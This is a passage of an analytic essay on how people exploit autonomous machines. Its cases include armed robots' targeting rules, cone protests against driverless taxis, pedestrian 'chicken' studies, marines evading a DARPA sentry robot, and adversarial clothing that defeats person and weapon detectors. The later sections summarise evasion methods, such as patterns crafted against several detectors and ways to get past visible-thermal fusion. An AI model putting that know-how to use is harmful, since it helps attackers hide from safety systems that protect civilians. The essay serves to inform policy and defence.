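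A robot that never fires near civilians gives fighters a reason to stay close to them. Sharkey recounts an example from *The Economist* in which a drone is about to attack a car full of terrorists, but waits until the car has overtaken a school bus. A driver who knew the drone would wait would stay beside the bus. The law accepts some harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military gain, and Arkin's governor follows the law here. A complete ban on firing near civilians would protect the children on the bus from this drone, but it would also encourage fighters to travel with children, who would then be in danger from every other weapon on the battlefield. An army could avoid the problem by using the robot only in a zone that it can keep closed to civilians.

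The fourth rule, never to fire in doubt, comes closest to the treaty's presumption that an unidentified person is a civilian. Arkin's threshold τ is meant to enforce the same rule. Fighters can exploit it just by being hard to classify. They can wrap their rifles in cloth and walk among men carrying tools, or raise their hands halfway as though they might surrender. If they find that the robot always holds fire when unsure, they can step in front of it freely, as pedestrians would with a car that always brakes.

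Sharper sensors would help with the wrapped rifles. But suppose that one in twenty of the unarmed people who approach the robot is a fighter, and that he looks no different from the others. Even with a perfect camera, the robot could only put the probability that any one of them is a fighter at 5 percent. If the threshold τ is above 5 percent, the robot never fires at them. If τ is 5 percent or lower, it fires at all of them and kills nineteen civilians for each fighter.

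Arkin's design allows the robot to seek a second look, which might reveal more. But a person who stays half hidden behind a wall could use this to lure the robot away from its gate.

An army would probably combine several of these rules, which protects more civilians but doesn't make the robot harder to exploit. The governor blocks a shot when any one prohibition applies, so an enemy has to trigger only one, and each new prohibition gives him another to choose from.

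### Making the robot shoot the wrong person

Sometimes an enemy wants the robot to fire, because television coverage of one child it killed might do more to get the robots withdrawn than a year of attacks on them. Canning wrote that political support could disappear almost instantly if someone tricked armed robots into killing people they shouldn't.

An enemy could exploit a robot's rules by using children with empty rifles, as in Sharkey's example, because a camera couldn't show that the rifles were empty. A soldier might notice that a boy was crying, or that he held the rifle by the wrong end. A ban on shooting children would save him, but the enemy could then load the rifles, and the robot would not be allowed to fire back.

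Sharkey also imagined a little girl who points her ice cream at a robot to offer it some. The robot mistakes the cone for a weapon and kills her. Better object recognition has since made that mistake less likely. But an enemy who finds even one toy or tool that the robot mistakes for a gun can cause such deaths deliberately by handing it out in the street.

Canning's robot would be the easiest to misuse in this way, because it targets objects, which anyone can move. Sharkey asked what would happen if the enemy put weapons on the roof of a school or hospital. Arkin's governor should stop the robot from attacking the building if it is on the governor's map. It would give less protection to a family in an unmarked house if someone else put a rocket launcher on their balcony.

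A robot that returns fire is open to an even simpler trick. A fighter shoots at it once from a family's window and leaves by the back door. The robot correctly locates the source of the shot and fires into the room, where only the family remains. A delay would give the robot time to look into the room, but it would also give a gunman who had stayed there time to shoot again.

Canning's remedy was to record everything the sensors pick up before and during an attack, as police cars record traffic stops, so that the army would have evidence of the enemy's guilt. The recording might well prove that the first shot came from the window, but not who had put the launcher on the balcony the night before, unless the robot had been watching then. The army would also have to publish footage of its robot killing a family in order to defend itself publicly.

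### The girl with the goats

In *Army of None*, the book behind his talk, Scharre describes a real case in which an enemy used a child. In the spring of 2004, his sniper team climbed a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan to look for Taliban fighters. At daybreak a farmer spotted them. A girl of about five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, glancing at them. She was reporting their position by radio. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived, and the team fought them off. The noise brought out the whole village, and Scharre thought his team couldn't have stopped the crowd if it had rushed them. The team called for help to get out.

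According to Scharre, the law would have let the soldiers shoot the girl, because it sets no age limit for combatants and she was taking part in hostilities. He is equally sure that shooting her would have been wrong. When the soldiers discussed what to do differently next time, nobody mentioned shooting her. He argues that a robot programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked her.

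Some lawyers would qualify his reading of the law. Birhane (2021) accepts that armed forces can target children while they take a direct part in hostilities, but finds legal support for applying the notion of direct participation differently to children than to adults. An article on the Royal Society of Canada's website also argues for a child-specific approach to targeting. It describes a Sri Lankan air attack on what the government deemed a rebel training camp, which reportedly killed 61 minors, mostly girls. The facts are disputed, but the government insisted that a child who took up arms was a legitimate target.

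The Red Cross guidance's limit on unnecessary force, which Parks rejected, would also count against shooting the six-year-old girl, because soldiers could have stopped her with their hands.

What the soldiers knew at the time also matters. In the book, they heard the radio chirp but mistook it for the girl whistling to her goats, and realised only later that it was a radio. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, a report of another of Scharre's talks, says they "soon" realised she was a scout. If the book is right, they had good reason to suspect her while she was circling them, but they didn't know about the radio. The presumption in favour of civilians may still have protected her.

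Scharre's claim therefore holds only for a crude robot. A robot would have attacked the girl only if it had recognized what she was doing and had orders to shoot every lawful target it found. Arkin's governor wouldn't have let the robot fire unless it was obliged to engage scouts. A commander can also forbid a robot from ever shooting children.

A robot's rules should forbid it to shoot a child who is scouting for the enemy, but the enemy could then use children to find every robot on the front. Scharre told the Carnegie Council audience that after a girl scouted his team's position, the team planned to catch any civilian who came close the next time and search them for a radio. An armed robot could not do that. It could report the child and move before the fighters came, if it was fast enough and had no post to guard.

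### What soldiers, courts and secrecy can do about it

People who favour autonomous weapons can reply that all these tricks work on soldiers too. A child scouted Scharre's team, and a crowd nearly trapped it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the law of distinction doesn't contain. Lin and colleagues thought a robot needn't be ethically infallible, as long as it behaves better than soldiers.

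That seems a fair way to judge honest mistakes. The comparison is less favourable to robots when the enemy uses deliberate tricks, because soldiers differ. A story that gets a fighter past one sentry may fail with the next, but a trick that works on one robot should work on others of the same type. Scharre mentions that people have already exploited automated stock-trading programs that behaved predictably.

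Soldiers can also change their tactics quickly. Scharre's team discussed its mistakes as soon as it got back to the safe house. An army could update all its robots at once, which is faster than retraining thousands of soldiers. But someone first has to notice the trick, write a better rule and check that the new rule doesn't get other people killed.

Another reply is that many of the tricks are crimes. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to use children under fifteen to take an active part in hostilities and, in wars between states, to use civilians as shields. This may deter commanders who expect to face a court, but it will do little to deter those who already use children as scouts. Canning's recordings could help to convict commanders who are tried.

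Much of what works against a robot is legal. Fighters may hide, use camouflage or wait for dark, and civilians who only walk up to a robot commit no war crime. A crime by one side also does not release the other from its duties. A man who hands a child an empty rifle is guilty, but the army that sent the robot must still try not to shoot the child. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected.

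Armies can also keep a robot's rules secret or vary them. Secrecy works best for details such as how long the robot waits before it calls for help. Armies can't hide the main prohibitions, such as the rule against shooting unarmed people, because these come from published treaties.

Unpredictable changes can make the robot harder to study. If a commander sends soldiers to one in three suspicious approaches, chosen at random, someone who tests the robot five times has only a 13 percent chance of never meeting them, since (2/3)⁵ is about 0.13. The commander could also vary the robot's position and the hours when it is on guard. But he can't have it shoot unarmed strangers at random, so he can vary its gunfire only by sometimes sparing people it could lawfully shoot, which helps the enemy.

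Article 36 also proposed prohibiting systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force, which would rule out a robot that varied its own conditions for firing. It wanted people to understand where and when a weapon would use force. Villagers need to know this too, because they can keep clear of a robot only if they know how close is too close. If an army posts the distance on a sign, fighters can also read it.

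## Civilians who stop driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are unarmed, but they show how the public treats a ground robot once people know that it will stop rather than hit someone. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has run them in San Francisco for more than four years and says it has provided millions of rides there, so most people evidently leave the cars alone. A few have found that they can keep a car from moving for minutes at a time by standing next to it or using a traffic cone.

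### Cones on the bonnet

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and its rival Cruise in San Francisco. According to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), a car with a cone on it stayed frozen until someone removed the cone, and the group did this dozens of times in a few months. It also demonstrated the method in a TikTok video (Taylor, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, 2023), so anyone with a cone could copy it. A Mission Local reporter followed four members on bicycles one Saturday night in July. They met at about 9:30 and had reached their third and last car by 10:40.

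The protesters objected to companies testing the cars on public streets. One told Curry (2023), in *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them*, that residents had never agreed to be guinea pigs. Another, in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, said the group also thought the cones made a funny picture. Later that month the group posted a mock salute to "Comrade Cruise" after two of the company's cars stalled at opposite ends of a block, with human drivers caught between them.

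Waymo called the protests "vandalism", according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, while Cruise pointed out that its cars gave free rides to late-night workers and delivered meals to people short of food. Neither reply included a technical fix. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its taxis in December 2024, so the later incidents all involve Waymo. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) says that Waymo's cars now drive a bit more aggressively than at first but remain very cautious around crossings when pedestrians are near.

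### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

That caution can trap passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and screamed at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot". SFist, citing a *New York Times* report, says the car would not move while he stood so close. Waymo's support line told the passengers to stay inside. They could not take over the driving, and the company did not steer the car remotely. Some onlookers reportedly cheered the man on. After six minutes he wandered far enough away for the car to drive off, and the police arrived later.

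The car behaved as its designers intended. SFist asks whether it should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the man. The twenty-metre line around the armed robot raises the same problem. A car that drives on when someone blocks it will get its passengers away from an attacker, but it will eventually run over somebody who has only stumbled in front of it.

Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a worse attack from May 2026. Two people shattered the windscreen of a Waymo late at night while a passenger, Sherman Watson, sat in the front seat. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. The car's cameras would have recorded the attack, but a recording doesn't deter attackers if the company withholds it. Waymo refused to give Watson the footage, and according to Barmann, the police couldn't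 seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

Another passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, thought he was safer without a driver. Five people on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open the doors. He told the *Times* that a human driver might have panicked and made him hand over his wallet or phone. Arkin makes a similar case for armed robots because they don't panic either.

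Some attackers wanted to destroy the car. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymos on fire. In July 2026, a man climbed onto one at a busy junction in East Hollywood and pulled out parts of it while traffic stood still. Officers dragged him off and arrested him, according to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*. San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with felony vandalism in August 2025, but only after four incidents.

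These cases all reached the news, so we can't tell from them how often people attack the cars. Driverless taxis also burn or stop when nobody has attacked them. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo in San Francisco caught fire on 4 July 2026 after driving over a firework. The same night, a line of Waymos waited behind one that had broken down instead of driving round it, and traffic backed up into a park. During a power cut the previous December, Waymos blocked streets across the city because they couldn't reach the remote staff who help them when traffic lights fail.

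Nobody planned either traffic jam, but someone could learn from them how to stop machines deliberately. Blocking one machine may stop every machine of the same type behind it, and overloading or jamming the link to the human helpers may stop many more. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state in July 2026 that Waymo should have to prove it can handle such situations before deployment.

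### Why it pays to step in front

Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted much of this in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), before driverless taxis were common. He compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way to a human driver, even when they have priority, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver may be drunk or distracted. They know that a driverless car is neither and will obey the law, so they can step out whenever it has room to brake. He wrote that, for the passenger, this would be like "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

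The argument assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves, a point that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* takes from his paper. People can recognise Waymos by the sensors on the roof. Early evidence came from driverless minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports that once local people learned that the buses stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them. Some pedestrians did it for fun while the passengers were trying to get to work.

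*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models the problem as a game called sequential chicken, played by a pedestrian and a car whose paths cross at a right angle. The model divides each path into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares). They can see each other's position but can't steer, stop or signal. Each loses a little for every second of delay, and both lose far more if they collide.

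A player's best move depends on the value of the next turn, so the solution works backwards from the crossing point. If the car is *y* squares away and the pedestrian *x*, the value *v*(*y*, *x*) of their position is calculated from the values of the four positions they could reach next: *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1), *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2), *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) and *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crash costs each player the equivalent of 100 seconds and that giving way costs one second. If they are level on the last turn when they can still avoid a crash, the payoffs in seconds are:

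| | Car goes slow | Car goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes slow** | Both −100 | Pedestrian −1, car 0 |
| **Pedestrian goes fast** | Pedestrian 0, car −1 | Both −100 |

Going slow together is as bad as going fast together, because the players stay level and meet at the crossing anyway.

If the car always goes slow, the pedestrian should always go fast, since they lose nothing by it. Each pedestrian then delays the car by a second, and on a busy street it never gets through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

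The car does better if the pedestrian can't be sure what it will do. Let *s* be the chance that the car goes slow. A pedestrian who goes fast then loses 100(1 − *s*) seconds on average, and one who goes slow loses 100*s* + (1 − *s*). These losses are equal when *s* is 99/199, or just under a half. The same calculation applies with the roles reversed, so at the game's equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, each goes slow with that probability.

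Two players who reach this turn with neither ahead therefore crash about half the time. Few get that far, because on any earlier turn one of them may have slowed and let the other go first. But the chance of a crash never falls to zero, so in this model a car must sometimes risk hitting someone to make progress.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call this "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution". They say that if a company deliberately programmed such a risk and someone died, the law might treat the death as premeditated killing. They propose replacing the rare disaster with frequent small penalties, such as a horn blast, a jet of water or a car that comes uncomfortably close.

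### What people did in the experiments

The research group has tested its model on volunteers several times, and the results depended heavily on how real the danger seemed. In 2018, sixteen people played it in pairs as a board game, sometimes for chocolate. Camara and colleagues found that the players cared more about saving time than about avoiding a crash, which involved only two counters on a board. In virtual reality, where a car drove at them, people cared far more about avoiding the collision.

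*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes the group's first test with a real vehicle. Soni and Fox asked 27 people to cross in front of it 20 times each, and a computer running the model decided whether it slowed down. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the volunteers had to walk in small steps to match. An operator on board held down a switch that cut the power when released.

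The volunteer pedestrians won 57 percent of the contested encounters. That figure is weak evidence about real streets, because the operator kept adjusting the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close. The pedestrians behaved as if a collision would be no worse than losing about three seconds, probably because the vehicle was so slow and they knew that someone would stop it.

The operator had to make three emergency stops. All three volunteers said afterwards that they had been testing him on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the safety switch. They had no grievance against the vehicle and nothing to gain by stopping it, but they had read in their instructions that someone would step in if they were in danger.

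### A penalty that makes blocking unattractive

Sequential chicken describes people who want to cross the road. But someone who puts a cone on a taxi wants to delay it, so deterring him requires something other than a longer encounter.

Suppose blocking the machine is worth 5 units of satisfaction to a person. If the machine always yields and he faces no penalty, he gains 5 every time. If he also faces a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 60, his expected loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6. Blocking is then worth 5 − 6 = −1 on average, so he does better to stay on the pavement.

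The penalty can be non-violent, such as a fine, a night in a cell or a bill for the damage. It can be light if it is likely enough, since a 60 percent chance of losing 10 is also an expected loss of 6. Millard-Ball expected some cities to respond by ticketing pedestrians and putting fences between the pavement and the road, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. Camara and Fox cite reports that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers.

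By the same calculation, the penalty doesn't deter everyone. A man in a rage, who might value the attack at 20, still gains 14. Large crowds also reduce the expected penalty. If the police can catch only two people, each member of a group of twenty faces a 10 percent chance of arrest, but in a group of a hundred the chance is 2 percent. The expected penalty then falls to 1.2, and blocking is worth 3.8 again. Masks and darkness also lower the chance of arrest, and the cone protesters used both.

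A penalty doesn't deter people who have never heard of it. A visitor from another city, for example, may step in front of the car without knowing about the fine. A warning would help him if he understood it, but would do less for a small child, who can't weigh a 10 percent chance and may just want to see the car stop. Raising the penalty doesn't change what either of them does and only makes the consequences worse for someone who meant no harm.

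### What changes when the machine has a gun

People would probably test an armed robot's limits too, even if they weren't its enemies, at least where they trusted it not to shoot. People having fun made the minibus passengers late for work, and a robot's operator could face a similar crowd with a few fighters in it.

If an army follows the law and people know it, a person who is clearly an unarmed civilian has little more to fear from its armed robot than from a driverless taxi. The threat in sequential chicken works because the car might hit a pedestrian who has only refused to give way, but an army can't lawfully give its robot a small random chance of shooting unarmed civilians. Where people don't know the rules, fear may keep them away, but a villager who doesn't know them can also misread a warning and be killed.

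The army would have to rely on milder penalties, which require someone nearby to impose them. Taxi companies work in cities with police, courts and insurance. The man in East Hollywood was in custody soon after he climbed onto the car, and even an attacker who runs away may face charges months later. At the front, the soldiers who would make the arrest may be under fire, and a fighter who gets back to his own side is out of any court's reach for now. Arrest is more practical around a base in an occupied town, if the army has troops to spare.

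Deterrence is also harder when people have more to gain. People hold up a taxi to satisfy a grudge or get a funny picture, but stopping an armed robot might let a whole unit through a gate. If a fighter values that at 500 instead of 5, a 10 percent chance of punishment deters him only if the punishment would set him back more than 5,000. Any punishment may struggle to frighten him, since he already risks his life every day.

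Unlike a taxi, an armed robot has no passengers to protect, so its operator could let a man pound on it until he got bored, as the man in San Francisco eventually did. But waiting is riskier with an armed robot, because ten minutes alone with one like SWORDS may be enough for someone to unbolt its machine gun, whereas a vandal would only wreck a taxi.

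## Marines who reached a sentry robot undetected

Eight US marines once won a game because a robot failed to detect them, whereas people who block a driverless taxi rely on the car detecting them. Paul Scharre describes the game in *Four Battlegrounds*, his 2023 book on military AI. The robot came from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA wanted a machine that could warn an infantry squad when people were approaching.

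### The game at the roundabout

According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to give its software examples of people. On the seventh day, the robot stood in the middle of a roundabout while eight marines tried to touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. Press reports don't explain how the other three reached the robot.

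Scharre heard this from Phil Root, an Army officer. Army Times' *DARPA program blending robots in the squad to find and destroy threats* (2018) names Root as the manager of the Squad X Core Technologies programme. Root knew the project well, but readers get his account second-hand, and details differ between retellings. For example, WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), a university magazine's article on the book, gives the distance covered by somersaulting as 300 yards.

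*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (Business Insider, 2023) quotes a DARPA spokesperson who did not deny the story but said it seemed to refer to "an early prototype test". The spokesperson added that detection exceeded expectations in the next experiment, which had a far harder setting, but gave no figures.

Business Insider could not establish when the game took place. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) reports the first test of a follow-on programme, so the marines probably played the game in 2018 or earlier. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since.

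The press accounts also leave out which detection software the robot ran, the lighting, and how far away it could normally pick out a person, and they do not mention a weapon. Most seriously, they do not report how often the robot detected marines who simply walked up to it on the seventh day. If it missed many of them too, the tricks mattered less than they appear to in the story.

### Why examples of walking people were not enough

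A person detector is usually a neural network, which is software whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers collect images in which someone has drawn a box around each person. Training adjusts the numbers until the network draws similar boxes itself. The trained network gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software reports a person when the score is above a chosen threshold.

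This procedure never gives the network a definition of a person, so the network uses whatever visual patterns separated people from their surroundings in the training images. If everyone in those images was walking, the patterns may amount to an upright outline with a head and two legs. A somersaulting marine looks quite different from that outline. Engineers call this problem distributional shift, which occurs when software receives data unlike its training data. Root told Scharre that a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, but a person looks different when standing, walking or carrying a weapon.

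More training examples would probably have enabled the robot to detect the two marines who somersaulted, because they were in full view. The cardboard box is a harder case because it completely hid the person inside. A guard would still have known that somebody was in it, because he knows that boxes don't cross roads by themselves. More pictures of people wouldn't teach a robot this.

A simple motion alarm might have detected all eight marines, but stray dogs, blowing rubbish and children playing in a box would also set it off. It could be used to alert a guard, but it would be unsafe to let it trigger a gun.

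### Hiding a person and disguising one

The marines hid their presence from the robot. A fighter can instead walk up in plain view with a pistol under his coat, so that the robot detects a person but takes him for a civilian. Both tricks keep the robot from engaging an enemy. A detector that finds every person in view would defeat the first trick, but it would not reveal the hidden pistol. An enemy can also make a civilian look like a fighter to get the robot to attack the civilian.

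Most recent research on deliberate deception is about hiding. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dressed two actors in clothes with a computer-designed pattern meant to lower a detector's confidence score. As the actors turned in circles in front of a camera, Faster R-CNN, a well-known detector, failed to mark them as people in 96 percent of frames. The researchers then added nine published defences, one at a time. Even with the best of these, the detector missed actors in the same clothes in 65 percent of frames.

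*AdvTiles* (2026) reports that its patterned clothes escaped detection more than 90 percent of the time from most angles, while a soldier's ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Designing the clothes takes more skill than using a cardboard box, but anyone can wear them once they are made.

Weapon detectors have a harder task, because a gun fills far less of the picture than a person. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists further difficulties, including poor video, guns of many shapes, hands or objects in the way, and similar-looking things held at odd angles. The training images may also be too easy. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Rastogi, 2025) used as one source a database of guns in films, where actors tend to hold them where the audience can see them.

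Detectors can still score well in tests. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) found 90 percent of the weapons in 2,191 new images, and 94 percent of its detections were correct. But only 444 of the images had no weapon. On a street where nearly everyone is unarmed, the detector would have far more chances to raise a false alarm for each weapon it found.

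A camera also can't detect a gun that is hidden or out of view. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed another student with a pistol while a gun-detection system was running. Its maker, Omnilert, confirmed in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) that the gun never came into view of a camera with the software switched on. Thermal cameras can sometimes show a weapon under clothing, but *DEF-YOLO* (2025) notes that this depends on the temperature difference between the weapon and the body. That difference shrinks as the body warms the metal.

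Detection systems also make the opposite error and mistake harmless objects for weapons. A Florida school went into lockdown after a system mistook a clarinet for a gun (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). In October 2025, Omnilert's software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun at Kenwood High School near Baltimore. Researchers have also caused such errors on purpose. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) cites an older experiment in which slight changes to pictures of turtles made a classifier label them as rifles.

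### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate weapon detector mostly flags unarmed people if few passersby are armed. Suppose 1,000 people pass a robot and 10 of them are armed. If the detector flags 95 percent of the armed people and 2 percent of the rest, it flags 9.5 armed people and 19.8 unarmed people on average. About 32 percent of its flags are therefore correct.

In general, if a share *p* of the people are armed, and the detector flags a share *d* of the armed and *f* of the unarmed, the share of flags that are right is

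*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 1 percent, there are 99 unarmed people for every armed one, so even a small *f* produces many false flags.

Suppose the fighters start concealing their weapons and the detector flags only 20 percent of the armed people (2 of 10). It still flags about 20 unarmed people, so only about 9 percent of its flags (2 of 22) are correct. If the robot fired at everyone flagged, it would shoot as many unarmed people as before but stop only 2 armed ones.

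An enemy could also raise *f* by giving out toys or tools. If it rose from 2 to 6 percent, the robot would flag 59 unarmed people, and only 14 percent of its flags would be correct even if every fighter's weapon were in plain view. A correct flag also doesn't make someone a lawful target, since the armed person may be a shepherd with an old rifle.

Real security checks produce similar proportions. During a one-month trial of walk-through scanners in the New York subway in 2024, police made nearly 3,000 searches. According to The Independent's *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, police recorded 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, about 9 percent of the alarms were correct.

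Baltimore's school weapon scanners do worse. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30 percent of 14,000 entries each morning set off an alert, or roughly 4,200 a day. Items like laptops and drink cans caused nearly all of them. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. School staff can settle each alert by looking in a bag, which an armed robot on its own can't do.

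### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but makes the detector miss more armed people. The table continues the example of 1,000 people, 10 of them armed. The middle row uses the rates already given, and the other two use invented rates to show this tradeoff.

| Threshold | Unarmed people flagged | Armed people missed, weapons visible | Armed people missed, weapons concealed |
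|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.5 | 8 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 9.5 |

If the robot fires on every flag, the first column of numbers counts wrongful engagements and the other two count failures to engage. Raising the threshold from middle to high makes the robot flag 18 fewer unarmed people but miss 2 or 3 more fighters with visible weapons. The robot flags almost none of the fighters with concealed weapons at the high threshold, and flags 4 of them at the low one, along with 99 unarmed people.

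How much a missed fighter matters depends on what the robot guards, as in the earlier calculation about people asleep behind a gate. If every armed person is an attacker, shooting the people flagged at the middle threshold leads to fewer deaths only if each attacker who gets through would kill more than about two people. After the fighters conceal their weapons, that figure rises to about ten. A commander who set the threshold before the fighters adapted could then be shooting people without the original justification, and he would have little warning because the number of flags would hardly have changed.

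The robot could also use different thresholds for different actions. A low score could be enough to turn a camera or alert a soldier, while a warning could require a higher score. The army could allow gunfire only in cases that a person has checked. This would make the low threshold much less dangerous, though somebody would have to deal with all the alerts.

### More varied training and more kinds of sensor

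If the Squad X team had filmed marines rolling, crawling and carrying branches, its detector would probably have caught more of them. But the marines could then have tried something else. Zhang and colleagues measured how often an opponent could evade a better-trained detector by adapting to it. One of their defences was a detector trained on deliberately altered images. It missed 5 percent of frames when the actors wore clothes designed to fool the ordinary detector, but 77 percent when they wore new clothes designed to fool the improved one.

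That result may understate how much training can help, because the altered images contained faint noise rather than patterned clothes. A detector trained on patterned clothes might be harder to fool. Its engineers would still have to guess what the next opponent will wear, and he can test his choice before he approaches.

Adding a thermal camera could help more, since a pattern that confuses an ordinary camera needn't work on a thermal one, but clothing can be designed to defeat both. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested such clothing in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They filmed five volunteers with both kinds of camera at 2 to 15 metres, indoors and outdoors and at different times of day, and took 5,220 pairs of images from the videos. Three detectors that combined the two pictures missed people in ordinary clothes 15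 to 20 percent of the time and people in the specially designed clothes 74 to 79 percent of the time.

Two other detectors, each using only one of the cameras, missed people in the special clothes 61 and 64 percent of the time. The detectors also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that combining cameras makes detection worse. It does show that adding a second camera doesn't guarantee detection of someone who has prepared for it. The study also gives a reason to distrust simulations, because the same five detectors missed people in ordinary clothes less than 1 percent of the time on simulated images.

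Keeping its choice of detector secret helps an army mainly against an opponent who prepares for a single detector. In the simulations, clothes designed against one detector escaped a different one, YOLOv11, no more than 1 percent of the time. But when Zhu and colleagues designed a pattern against several detectors at once, it escaped four others, which they had not used in the design, 76 to 99 percent of the time.

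A robot with two sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose two weapon detectors each detect 95 percent of armed people and wrongly flag 2 percent of unarmed people, as in the example, and their errors are unrelated. If the robot flags someone only when both agree, it finds 9 of the 10 armed people and wrongly flags fewer than one unarmed person in 1,000. If either is enough, it misses almost no armed people but wrongly flags 39 unarmed ones. A fighter can defeat the first rule by getting past either sensor. To defeat the second, he has to get past both, but a false alarm from either one can get a civilian shot.

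### Watching for longer

A robot usually has more than one picture of an approaching person. *VFACamou* (2026), another study of patterned clothing, measures evasion as the share of video frames in which the detector misses the wearer. If each frame were an independent test, even a wearer missed in 96 percent of frames would have only about a 2 percent chance (0.96¹⁰⁰) of staying undetected over 100 frames.

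But successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, so a detector that misses one frame is likely to miss the next. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) describes clothing meant to evade detection throughout a video. More frames also mean more chances for a false alarm. To limit false alarms, the weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* waits for several frames to confirm a detection, so it may miss a fighter whose gun shows only for a moment.

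Tracking can add information that no single frame contains. If software tracks a man as he walks behind a wall and a cardboard box comes out the other side, that sequence is a reason to treat the box as a person. Tracking would have been less useful at the roundabout if the marines were already in the box when the robot first saw it.

Soldiers can also judge someone's intent by watching how they respond to warnings. Root also worked on URSA, a DARPA project that tried to tell hostile people from civilians in cities. In Route Fifty's *Can autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019), he described a van speeding towards a checkpoint. Soldiers have 15 seconds to decide whether it is full of explosives or children. They put out a stop sign, then send up a flare or fire warning shots, and learn a little more from each response. Root wanted drones and ground robots to give such warnings earlier,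 with a human in charge, so that civilians could leave before soldiers arrived.

He acknowledged that someone who ignores a warning may be deaf, and that an innocent person with a drone in his face might throw a rock at it. He was "not convinced that it's going to work", though he thought someone should try. A fighter who knows the tests can also pass them by stopping at the sign and turning round when told to.

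### What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

Amoroso and colleagues argue for keeping a human in control as a fail-safe, because no operator would mistake a school bus for an ostrich. An operator watching the roundabout would surely have noticed the Marines giggling inside the box. But they also point out that an enemy can deceive the software that advises an operator into giving false information.

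How much the operator helps depends on what he sees. In the example with concealed weapons, an operator who checks all 22 flags can clear most or all of the 20 unarmed people. But if he sees only flagged people, he never looks at the 8 fighters the detector missed. The detector flagged none of the marines, so he would have had nothing to check. To catch them, he would have had to watch the whole scene himself, and the detector would have saved him little work.

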